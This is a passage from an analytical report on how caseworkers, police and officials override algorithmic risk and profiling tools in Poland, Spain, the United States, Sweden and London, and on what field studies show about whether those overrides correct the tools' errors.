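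Staff rarely overrode the tool, but many job centres were dissatisfied with it. In 2016 the ministry surveyed 327 job centres, and Flaszyńska reports that 44.6 percent said profiling did not help them direct support better, while 80.1 percent wanted the rules changed. Much of the discontent was about the help each profile allowed, and 87.8 percent thought the lists of permitted help were unsuitable. Overriding a profile did not solve that problem. A counsellor who agreed that a man was far from finding work, but thought he would still benefit from training, could get it for him only by recording him as more employable than she believed he was.

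### A ministry that took agreement for accuracy

The Polish ministry used the override rate as evidence that the tool worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues obtained the ministry's internal statistical reports, some of them through a campaign group that had won access to the algorithm in court. In these reports, the ministry treated the absence of mass objections from staff as a sign that the tool measured what it was supposed to measure, but did not properly test whether it did. In one report, it proposed relying on the staff's intuition and treating each change of profile as a sign that the tool had made an error. By that measure, the tool was right more than 99 percent of the time.

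A low override rate is evidence that the profiles were accurate only if counsellors changed the ones they thought were wrong. The ministry knew that they often did not, and its own documents noted that staff avoided making changes. It later added a list of ready-made justifications to the software to make changes easier, but the rate before then was poor evidence of accuracy.

It is hard to say what better evidence would have looked like, because the Polish tool scored "employment potential", which nobody can observe. In many countries, profiling tools instead predict whether a person will still be unemployed after a set period, which the agency can later check. The Polish ministry also tuned the scoring to produce groups of a chosen size. It aimed to put 60 percent of people in Profile II and 20 percent in each of the other two, then changed the targets to 70 and 15 percent. A person could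 therefore move from Profile III to Profile II without any change in their life. The ministry estimated that the new scoring would affect more than 10 percent of unemployed people, far more than counsellors ever reclassified by overriding.

There is independent evidence that the tool made mistakes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that, in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. But no one can tell how many overrides were corrective, because neither the law nor the ministry defined the right profile for each person. The early records do show that counsellors openly corrected no more than 6 in every 1,000 profiles in the first half-year, however many were wrong.

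Poland abolished profiling in June 2019, a year after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified what personal data the tool could use. That objection applied regardless of how many errors counsellors caught.

### Where Spain's 95 percent comes from

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer interviews the woman, consults other evidence and fills in a form with several dozen items, such as whether the man used a weapon or has become more violent in the past six months. The software then assigns a risk level, which ranged from negligible to extreme in older versions. The police mainly make follow-up calls at the lowest levels and may guard the woman around the clock at the highest.

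Officers are usually said to accept VioGén's score about 95 percent of the time. A 2024 New York Times investigation, which The Star republished in Malaysia, attributes the figure to officials. A later New York Times article, which ran in The Star as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presents it as the Times's own finding. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) had already attributed it to a 2014 study, which it does not name.

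The officials who spoke to the newspaper may have been repeating the 2014 result, or they may have had newer data that happened to match. None of the three articles gives the number of cases, the period or a breakdown by risk level. The safest reading is that officers rarely changed the score in or before 2014. Spain has since revised the form and scoring substantially at least twice.

A breakdown by risk level would help because officers may only have been able to raise scores. AlgorithmWatch describes the override as a power to raise the score when an officer thinks it understates the danger. The New York Times says more generally that police are trained to overrule the system if the evidence supports it. If officers could only raise scores, they wanted more protection for the woman in all of the 5 percent. That would be a better use of overrides than the same 5 percent split evenly between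 raising and lowering, since wrongly lowering a score can leave someone in danger without protection.

The tool made mistakes that officers could have corrected. A 2017 study by the team behind VioGén put its AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a woman who was attacked again than to one who was not, so VioGén ranked such pairs wrongly between a fifth and a third of the time. That accuracy is respectable for a prediction about human behaviour, but it still leaves many women with misleading scores.

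The figures on repeat violence give a rough ceiling for what officers could have achieved. According to the interior ministry, 8 percent of women at negligible risk and 14 percent of those at low risk later reported further harm. These two groups made up 83 percent of active cases in 2024, so women in them who later reported further harm accounted for between 7 and 12 percent of all cases. If officers changed 5 percent of scores and every change was for one of these women, they would have reached at most three-quarters of them, and perhaps fewer than half. No officer could be that accurate, and most women scored as low risk will not report further harm.

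### The 98 homicides

The New York Times also examined reports that a Spanish judicial body published in most years from 2010 to 2022, which included the risk scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The interior ministry says 247 assessed women have been killed this way since 2007, but it refused to disclose their scores. It also objected to the newspaper's method because some of the women were killed more than a year after their first assessment, and some by a different partner from the one the police had assessed.

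Even if the tool worked fairly well, many victims would have low scores, as 55 of the 98 did, because the great majority of women in the system have low scores. If the 2024 shares also held in earlier years, women with higher scores made up 17 percent of those in the system but 43 of the 98 killed. Their risk of being killed was then nearly four times that of women with low scores, despite the extra protection they received. The score therefore does distinguish between more and less dangerous cases, though women with low scores are clearly not safe.

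We can learn even less about the officers from the 98 cases. If an officer raised a low score and the extra protection saved the woman's life, she does not appear in a list of homicides. To judge how well officers override scores, researchers would need to sample from all women with low scores, including those who came to no harm, and check how often the evidence in the file pointed to a higher risk.

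One case shows where the process can fail. In January 2022, neighbours near Madrid heard Lobna Hemid screaming as her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the score, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. According to the police report, Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours told the newspaper that the police had not interviewed them, and staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble, said the same. An officer who looked only at the completed form might have found nothing to contradict the score, because the police had apparently not interviewed the people who could have given them reason to raise it.

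Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her score rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Correcting the error required better information from her, which takes an officer time and skill to get. One police union told the newspaper that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

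A score that the police accept can also influence the next person who is supposed to check it. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly.

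Raising a woman's score also commits police to patrols that other women may need. A commander in Seville, where about 20 new cases arrive every day, said his force did not have the staff or budget to protect every victim. This gives officers a reason to leave borderline scores alone, even if no supervisor would object to a change.

### The Spanish reforms of 2019 and 2025

In March 2019, Spain added a second calculation to VioGén that estimates the risk of a lethal attack. A high result can raise the woman's overall score automatically and alert prosecutors and judges. AlgorithmWatch reports that after the change, the number of extreme-risk cases rose and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled.

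The new calculation automatically made adjustments that officers previously had to make by hand. An officer who would once have raised a score from medium to high might now see "high" on the screen and accept it. The statistics would then include one fewer override, although the woman received the same protection. The acceptance rate could have risen after 2019 without officers becoming less careful. It could also have fallen if officers thought the new scores were too high and had the power to lower them.

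In January 2025, the government announced a larger overhaul that officials described as long planned. The new system, VioGén 2, can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Police must enter more information about each victim, agencies can share information more easily, and some women will receive personalised protection plans. A judge who used to work on gender violence for the government suggested that adding health and education records would also improve the system.

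Better information might have helped Hemid, whose neighbours and children's school knew things that the police did not. Removing the lowest label means that a woman such as González Escarraman would get at least a low score. But these changes mostly concern what goes into the software and what the police do with the result. A longer form could even leave officers less time to think about whether the score makes sense. If Spain publishes a new acceptance rate, it won't be directly comparable with the old 95 percent, because it will describe different scores based on different information.

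### An American tool that moved towards its officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain migrants while their cases proceed. Originally, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. An officer could depart from the recommendation, and a supervisor could overrule the officer.

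The override rate fell from about 22 percent in the tool's first year to 7.6 percent after ICE adjusted the tool. Koulish and Calvo, who studied how officers and the tool influenced each other, show that officers' dissent shaped the later, harsher scoring. The tool had moved closer to what officers already wanted to do, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that they had become complacent.

Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 people and officers detain 22 of them anyway. The agency then rewrites the scoring so that the tool recommends detention for 15 of those 22. The officers make the same decisions as before, but they now override 7 recommendations instead of 22. Nobody has checked whether the 15 people were dangerous or likely to disappear, so the lower rate shows only that the tool and the officers agree more often.

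Using overrides to improve a tool is reasonable if most of them are corrective. Office A's overrides could improve a tool, but Office B's would make it worse, so the agency needs to know which kind of office it has before it adjusts anything. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the Polish ministry considered reprogramming its tool to predict which profiles counsellors would change and to make those changes automatically. It does not seem to have done so, but counsellors' changes were among its reasons for moving the cut-offs between profiles.

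### What happened when the tool stopped recommending release

In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used this sudden change to measure how much the recommendation affects officials' decisions. People ICE processed shortly before the change should be much like those it processed shortly afterwards, so if releases drop abruptly when the recommendation disappears, the change to the tool is the likely cause.

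Releases fell from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent, so about five in every 100 people were detained who would previously have been released, though their circumstances had not changed.

After the tool's recommendations changed, officers followed its detention recommendations at only a slightly lower rate than before. If they had judged each person independently, they would have kept releasing roughly the same people and so overridden the tool more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the recommendation. Some officers may well have disagreed with the new recommendations but decided it was pointless to override them.

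Hausman's comparison is stronger evidence of the tool's influence than any override rate. When an official accepts a recommendation, the log cannot show whether she would have made the same decision without it. The comparison shows that the recommendation changed the decision for a substantial number of people. By contrast, the score barely influenced the college admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied.

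Officers may have treated the removal of the release option as an instruction from their employer, so the result does not show that they trusted the software too much. A new administration had taken office that year and was tightening immigration enforcement, which gave officers good reason to think that the agency wanted fewer releases. The sudden drop helps separate the tool's effect from that of the changing political climate, provided that no other new rule on releases took effect at the same time. It does not show whether officers were deferring to the software or obeying the people who programmed it, though the two may not differ much for an official whose own agency writes the scoring rules.

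Nobody knows how many of the additional people detained would have missed their hearings or harmed someone if ICE had released them, so it is also unclear whether detaining them was a mistake. The 2017 change affected how much of that risk the agency would accept but provided no new evidence of how large the risk was. An officer who released someone in 2018 might have departed from the policy then in force while correcting what would have been an error under the 2016 standards.

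### Releases that inspectors could not justify from the file

Officers were still using the tool in 2022 and 2023, when the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, examined how they used it. Officers had released 3 percent of people against a recommendation to detain them. The inspectors found that 71 percent of a sample of releases were poorly justified.

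The inspectors assessed the officers' justifications, not what happened afterwards, so their finding is not evidence that officers were bad at choosing whom to release, or that ICE resembles Office B. An officer who wrote only a few words may have had excellent reasons for releasing a sick man with a settled family, and even a bad decision can come with a full page of justification. Missing reasons are still a problem because they prevent anyone from checking the decision later or learning from it.

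The finding also covers only one kind of mistake. A sample of releases leaves out every case in which an officer followed a wrong recommendation to detain, even if the file barely explains the decision. If ICE responds by requiring fuller explanations only for releases, officers will have another reason to follow the tool. The override rate would probably fall below 3 percent. The remaining releases would be better documented, but people whom the tool had wrongly recommended for detention would be less likely to be released.

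## Field studies of whether overrides correct the system's errors

The inspectors who reviewed ICE's releases could check whether an officer had explained a decision, but they could not find out how a detained migrant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. An agency sees only the outcome of the decision it made, so it cannot simply count the overrides that were right.

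Suppose a tool recommends coaching for 100 jobseekers, and advisers override it for 20, who look for work alone. Twelve of the 20 find a job within six months. The advisers may have spotted people who did not need help, but we cannot tell whether they chose well without knowing how the other 80 would have managed alone, and all 80 got coaching. Comparing the 20 with similar people in the register does not solve this, because advisers may have picked them for reasons nobody recorded, such as a promising interview the following week. This missing information is more dangerous in child protection, because if a hotline worker decides against sending an investigator, the agency may never learn that someone was hurting the child.

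To get around the problem, researchers need accidental or random variation that the caseworkers did not control. They have used a software fault in Pennsylvania, trials that hid a score for randomly chosen families, and a Swedish booking system that gives jobseekers whichever adviser is free. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a technical constraint that limited when staff in another American county could see scores.

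### A fault that showed hotline workers the wrong score

Since August 2016, staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool to help decide which reports to investigate. It draws on county records about the children and adults involved, such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of welfare, and gives a score from 1 to 20. The first version had two models, one predicting whether the county would place the child in foster care and the other whether someone would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score reached 18, the tool flagged the report for "mandatory" investigation, though a worker could still decline if a supervisor approved.

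Some of the scores were wrong because some of the tool's real-time queries to county databases wrongly returned zeros. The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had none.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score shown to workers with the score the tool would have given with the right inputs. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law, leaving 11,802 where workers had a choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. After those investigations, the county took on more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Workers seem to have noticed dangers that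 the displayed scores understated.

They did less well with wrong flags. Workers declined to investigate 34 percent of all flagged reports and 43 percent of those that should not have been flagged, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. The difference is in the right direction, but it corresponds to a sensitivity of only about 0.2, compared with 1.7 for Anna, the imaginary adviser who was good at spotting errors.

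The same team, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalyzed the data with a more careful method in a 2022 paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They controlled for the month, the type of allegation and which worker took the call, and compared reports with the same *correct* score. The odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the screen showed too low a score as when it showed the correct one. This is odd, since a score that is too low should make people investigate less, or at best make no difference.

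The likely explanation is that the fault did not affect families at random. The researchers could partly predict from a case's features whether its score would be wrong, so the affected families differed from the rest. These families also seem to have been in more trouble than even their correct scores implied. After an investigation, the odds that the county would offer them services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high as for families with the same correct score and no error. Workers were apparently responding to something that neither score captured.

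Workers again seemed to have the most trouble with wrong flags. They investigated the 41 wrongly flagged reports more often than comparable reports without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither difference was significant under the researchers' strict test, and 41 cases is a very small sample. Fogliato and colleagues see a slight tendency towards automation bias, but reluctance to ask a supervisor for permission to override could also explain the pattern.

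### Resisting an error without noticing it

These results do not show that workers noticed the scores were wrong. A worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would also have sent investigators to dangerous homes with low scores.

Workers paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 77 percent of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent. But the score itself may have had little effect. When Fogliato and colleagues separated its effect from that of deserving a flag, they found that decisions tracked the score no more closely, on average, than before anyone could see it. Workers investigated a high share even of the reports that deserved a flag but did not get one. The researchers point out that most of these reports still displayed fairly high scores, and that workers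 may have learned from the tool to pay more attention to family history in general.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also imply that hotline workers did not discover the fault. They think workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, though this might also have persuaded them to stop checking the original records. So workers could protect many children from the tool's errors without alerting anyone that it was broken. An agency that wants staff to correct individual errors and also detect faults in the tool should not assume that staff who can do the first can do the second.

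Several things helped the workers resist. They had heard or read the allegation itself, and they could open the county's database, which held the correct history even when the tool's queries had returned zeros. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The order of work may have mattered too. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a worker first gathered information, assessed the risk and wrote a recommendation, and only then ran the tool and passed everything to a supervisor, who made the final decision. In the Zurich experiment and with the Catalan prison tool, people saw the system's answer from the start. Because the Allegheny workers had all these advantages at once, nobody can tell which of them led them to resist.

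The study also covers only one kind of error, in which the software calculated a score from bad inputs and the correct facts were a few clicks away. A score can mislead even when every input is right, because the family is unusual in a way the model cannot represent. Looking up the records would not reveal that kind of error.

### Hiding the score for half the families

In a randomised trial, researchers can compare outcomes for groups of children without determining which individual decisions were right. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met on weekdays to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score for a randomly selected half of the families but not for the other half. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

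The score, again from 1 to 20, gave the chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years, which was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1 and 48 percent for a score of 20. It was based largely on the family's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the current report. Staff knew this because they had helped design the tool and had practised on examples in which following the score would have been a mistake. Managers encouraged them to look at the score but did not monitor whether they did or penalise those who didn't. The teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

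Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Children averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries in the follow-up period without the score and 0.15 with it, a fall of 29 percent. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 6 to 51 percent, but other measures moved the same way. The share of children with the most extreme record of harm (the top 1 percent across both groups) fell from 1.6 to about 0.5 percent. Visits for cancer and COVID did not change, which makes it less likely that injury visits fell only because families were avoiding hospitals.

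The teams' decisions followed the score surprisingly little. They investigated around 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. An agency that measured compliance with the tool would have concluded that staff were ignoring it.

However, teams that saw a score chose different children to investigate. Later harm among the children they decided not to investigate was lower than when teams had no score, so they were missing fewer endangered children. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children these teams chose, compared with 6 percent without a score.

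### How a score can help people who do not follow it

Grimon and Mills explain this with a simple model. Each child has a true risk *r*, but the team sees only a noisy impression of it, *m* = *r* + *ε*. A sensible team combines that impression with the average risk *α* for children of that kind:

estimated risk = (1 − *γ*)*α* + *γm*, where *γ* = V(*r*) / (V(*r*) + V(*ε*)).

V stands for variance, so *γ* is the share of the variation in the team's impressions that reflects real differences between children. If the noise varies as much as the true risks do, *γ* is one half, and the team should give equal weight to its impression of a child and the average for similar children. Halving the variance of the noise raises *γ* to two thirds, so the team can give its impression more weight than the average.

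On their account, the score reduced the noise by summarising a long and disorderly case history, so the team could concentrate on information the tool did not have: the new allegation and how it fitted the family's past. The teams' notes offer some support for this. Teams with a score available were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits also occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear".

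The fall in injuries is better established than this explanation of it. Grimon and Mills had not planned to analyse the notes when they registered the trial, and they chose these groups of words after two more open-ended methods had found no pattern. The difference for siblings and custody falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that any listed score, whatever its value, might have reminded workers to think about the family's history.

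The model also predicts that teams will rely less on stereotypes, and the trial hints at this. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. However, only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

### Which high scores the teams set aside

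The trial also provides what may be the most direct field evidence of good overrides. The tool did not recommend a decision, but a score of 20 can reasonably be treated as a strong hint to investigate, and a decision not to investigate as an override. When teams could not see the score, the children with a 20 whom they did not investigate went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see it, they declined to investigate about the same share of these children, but those children suffered only slightly more harm than average. The teams seem to have become better at choosing which children with a 20 not to investigate. This comparison involves few children, and the result is on the edge of significance (p = 0.071).

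Grimon and Mills use this result to assess a rule that would require staff to investigate every child with a score of 20. The rule would have increased the number of investigations by a fifth. It could have helped teams that worked without a score but would have added little for teams that had one.

Would the tool have done better without the teams? State law prevented the researchers from trying this, because it requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. They instead estimated the best result that the tool could have achieved, using families from the group without scores:

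1. They ranked the children by score and marked the top 30 percent for investigation, to match the teams' actual rate.
2. Where the teams had made the same choice as the tool, they used what really happened.
3. Where the teams had investigated but the tool would not have, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm.
4. Where the tool would have investigated but the teams had not, they tried a range of assumptions about how much harm an investigation would have prevented.

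The third step clearly favours the tool. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the tool alone, unless investigations prevent implausibly large amounts of harm. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that letting the tool decide would probably not have improved results much.

### Supervisors who moved towards the score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which had a different pattern. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for children with lower scores. The children had fewer maltreatment reports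 afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

In this trial, the score led staff to make decisions more in line with it, whereas in Colorado it helped staff choose among families without making high scorers more likely to get a visit. Both trials report better outcomes, so how closely staff follow a score is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

The outcome in Northampton is somewhat harder to interpret than hospital visits, because a later report means that someone suspected maltreatment, not that it occurred. The placements themselves could also explain part of the fall in reports, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. The trial compares supervisors who had the score with supervisors who did not, so it does not measure whether those who had it were right when they set it aside.

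### Swedish jobseekers and the booking system

The best setting for evidence on that point is Sweden, where Rambjer could compare caseworkers with the tool. Jobseekers who register online choose a time for a remote meeting, and the agency then assigns the meetings to caseworkers at its central offices without regard to who booked them. This prevents jobseekers from picking lenient caseworkers and caseworkers from picking easy clients. When Rambjer checked the assignments, a jobseeker's age, education and country of birth strongly predicted the tool's score but had almost no connection with the kind of caseworker the person met.

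Each of the 892 caseworkers therefore had close to a random sample of the same pool of jobseekers. The caseworkers did not coach or monitor anyone, so lasting differences between one caseworker's clients and another's should come mostly from the caseworkers' decisions.

Rambjer assumed that someone who can tell who will find work unaided should send those people to search alone and keep the programmes for the rest. For each caseworker *j*, she calculated *M*(*j*), the share of people sent to search alone who had a full-time job within six months. She compared it with *A*(*j*), the share the tool would have achieved by sending the same proportion of people to search alone. If *M*(*j*) − *A*(*j*) is negative, the caseworker was less accurate than the tool would have been at directing help to the people who needed it.

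The selective labels problem affects *A*(*j*), because some of the people whom the tool would have sent to search alone actually entered a programme. To estimate their unaided outcomes, Rambjer borrowed a method that the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed in 2023 to study American judges. If a caseworker sent everyone to search alone, all her clients' unaided outcomes would be visible, and because her clients are a random sample, their employment rate would be what all jobseekers would achieve without a programme. No caseworker did this, but they sent between 71 and 97 percent of their clients to search alone, so Rambjer could plot employment against that percentage, fit a line and read off the value at 100 percent. Repeating this for people above a given score shows how the tool would have done with its cut-off at that score.

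The estimate assumes that the linear trend continues beyond the caseworkers observed. When Rambjer calculated the worst and best cases without that assumption, the range was too wide to support many conclusions.

| Who chooses the people to search alone | Their employment rate compared with choosing at random |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | +0.5 points |
| The tool with the agency's cut-offs | +1.8 points |
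| The tool's original ranking | +2.8 points |

Caseworkers' departures from the tool made targeting 1.3 percentage points worse, and only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the tool. (One sentence in Rambjer's paper puts caseworkers 0.5 points below random choice, but her other figures are consistent only with 0.5 points above it.) The agency's own cut-offs did nearly as much harm (last row). They varied with how long someone had been unemployed, and they made targeting about one point worse than ranking people by score alone.

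All of these differences are small, partly because the tool's predictions were not much better than chance, so a caseworker who overrode it lost little accuracy.

Caseworkers departed from the tool's advice in 13.5 percent of cases. They overrode 9 percent of its recommendations to let someone search alone and 54 percent of its recommendations to give someone a programme. The second figure is probably too high. The agency's data do not record the final decision, so Rambjer often had to infer it from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker followed the advice to give someone a programme but the place fell through, the case would count as an override.

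Because the booking system assigns clients to caseworkers at random, Rambjer could also compare caseworkers who often overrode the tool with those who seldom did. Compared with always following the tool, the average amount of overriding was associated with a drop of 1.4 percentage points in the share of jobseekers who found full-time work within six months. After twelve months, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

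### Poor forecasts or different aims

Rambjer thinks that bad judgment about who will find a job explains at most part of the Swedish results. Her main evidence comes from a form on which caseworkers had to record why they took someone off the list for coaching. She read and classified their answers, then looked at what happened to the people who went to search alone.

| Recorded reason | People | Employment compared with the average of 55.6% |
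|---|---|---|
| Has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Has a good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already gets help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

The second row tests caseworkers' forecasting most directly, and they did well. The tool had selected these people for coaching, the caseworkers disagreed, and 62 percent of the group found work. Rambjer argues that if poor forecasting explained the whole loss, this group would have done worse than people chosen at random.

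The bottom three rows show how a caseworker can score badly without making a forecast. The agency's rules exclude people who sit on a company's board or already get help elsewhere. These people had poor prospects, so a caseworker's targeting looked worse each time she left one of them to search alone, even though she had corrected the tool under the agency's rules. The people who declined are a less clear case, because the agency allows caseworkers to consider a jobseeker's wishes but also to insist.

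But Rambjer's argument has a gap, because caseworkers had to give reasons only when they overrode a recommendation of coaching. Her figures imply that around 11,000 of roughly 17,500 overrides put someone in a programme when the tool had advised letting the person search alone. Nobody recorded the reasons for those overrides, and poor forecasts could be concentrated among them. The average of 55.6 percent is also an imperfect comparison for people on the coaching list, who had usually been out of work for longer.

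What else might the caseworkers have been trying to do? Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as

*α*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *α*)*g*,

where *y* is the person's chance of finding work alone, *g* is how much the programme would raise that chance, and *α* is the weight that the agency puts on need. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20 percent chance alone and 22 percent with coaching, and another has 50 percent alone and 65 percent with coaching. The tool sees only *y* and recommends the first. If need counts for less than about 30 percent of the total, the second is the better choice. A caseworker who picks the second person would improve the agency's results while looking worse on a measure based only on need.

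If caseworkers had chosen the people who would benefit most, total employment should have risen, but it fell. Rambjer suggests that they may have tried to choose these people and failed, or that the benefits take more than a year to appear. Some may have wanted to spread places more evenly. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of people born in Sweden, a gap she estimates was larger than their prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it by giving programmes to 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of the Swedish-born, but overriding the tool was associated with lower employment among the Swedish-born and no clear difference among immigrants.

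The one in five caseworkers who beat the tool overrode it less often than the others. Overall, 42.7 percent of their clients were in full-time work after six months, compared with 37.5 percent of the others' clients. Some of that gap must be luck, because Rambjer used the number of clients who found work both to sort the caseworkers and to compare them.

### Judges, and a target closer to the aim

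Angelova, Dobbie and Yang applied their method to judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and found, as Rambjer reports, that the judges' departures from the algorithm made predictions less accurate on average. The Swedish result was in the same direction, but having a different aim is a weaker excuse for the judges. Detention stops defendants from missing court or committing new offences while they are held, so it prevents the most misconduct among those most likely to commit it. If the goal is to prevent misconduct, a good forecast is therefore enough to rank defendants, though it is not enough to rank jobseekers for coaching.

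Judges can have other goals, such as sparing a sick defendant a month in jail. Some may also have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Grimon and Mills cite an earlier version of the same research as evidence that skilled people can improve on an algorithm when they consider a defendant's mental health, addictions and finances. So some judges may override well even though judges do poorly on average.

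### Why people helped in one place and not in another

These studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The two American trials compared staff who had a score with staff who didn't, while the Swedish and bail studies compared staff who had a tool with the tool alone. A tool can improve people's decisions even when it would do better without them, as happened with the Californians who used accurate chatbots. Rambjer's figures cannot rule out that Swedish caseworkers would do even worse without their tool.

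But the Colorado teams also performed comparably to a generous estimate of what the tool could do alone, and most Swedish caseworkers did not. The most obvious difference is what the staff knew. The Colorado tool had no access to the allegation, which is usually the main reason to investigate or not. A tool without that information will often make errors that are obvious to anyone who has it. Workers in Allegheny County had both the allegation and the correct records. Swedish caseworkers had a conversation with the jobseeker, which added little on average in the agency's own test. Sometimes the conversation revealed a decisive fact, such as a job starting the next month, and caseworkers used it well.

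Whether overrides help also depends on what the tool predicts. Both tools predicted a stand-in for what the agency wanted to know. In Colorado, this was removal from home instead of danger to the child, and in Sweden it was a job within six months instead of the benefit from a programme. Such a mismatch lets staff improve on the tool only if they can judge the agency's real aim themselves. A team that reads an allegation can often tell whether a child may be in danger now. A Swedish caseworker would need to know whom coaching will help, which is hard to see in a short meeting and hard to learn without feedback. Her overrides can therefore follow the tool's target less closely without serving the agency's aim any better.

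The usual way of scoring overrides can also penalise good ones when the tool predicts the wrong outcome. Cheng and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool predicted its target outcomes better than workers did, but that workers had a different goal. The county later removed one of the tool's two predictions, which was whether someone would report the child again. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that high scores on this prediction could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. A worker who overrode such a score in 2017 might have been wrong about whether the child would be reported again and still have made the decision the county wanted.

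## Observation of police officers and caseworkers at work

Police can usually check a facial recognition match within minutes by asking the person for identification. Researchers who watch officers handle matches therefore avoid much of the argument about what a tool ought to predict. They can also hear officers' reasons and see how little time the officers have, neither of which an override log records.

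### From the camera to the street

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, mostly of wanted people. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six, which took place in Stratford, Soho and Romford. They sat with the officers in the control room, usually a van, talked to the teams on the street and attended the briefings.

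The software gave each pair of faces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.55 or more produced an alert. An operator then compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decided "on the balance of probability" whether they showed the same person. If she thought they did, she radioed a description to nearby officers, who stopped the person and asked for a name. The officers checked the name against an identity document or used a mobile fingerprint scanner.

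An alert is the system's recommendation, and an officer who dismisses it overrides the system. At every briefing, officers heard that an alert alone did not prove a match. At one, they also heard that the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

### What happened to 42 alerts

Fussey and Murray analysed 42 alerts.

| What officers did | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Rejected the match, so nobody checked the person's identity | 16 |
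| Accepted the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |
| Stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |

Officers overrode 38 percent of the alerts, a higher rate than in the Polish and Spanish cases. Even if all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, they filtered out only 16 of at least 30 wrong alerts, or 53 percent. If the four people who disappeared were also wrongly matched, the share falls to 47 percent.

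Even that may overstate how well the officers did, because some of the 16 matches they rejected could have been right. Four were almost certainly wrong: two paired people of different genders, one paired people of different ethnicities, and one paired a passer-by with a much older woman. If the other 12 were right, officers caught about a fifth of the wrong alerts.

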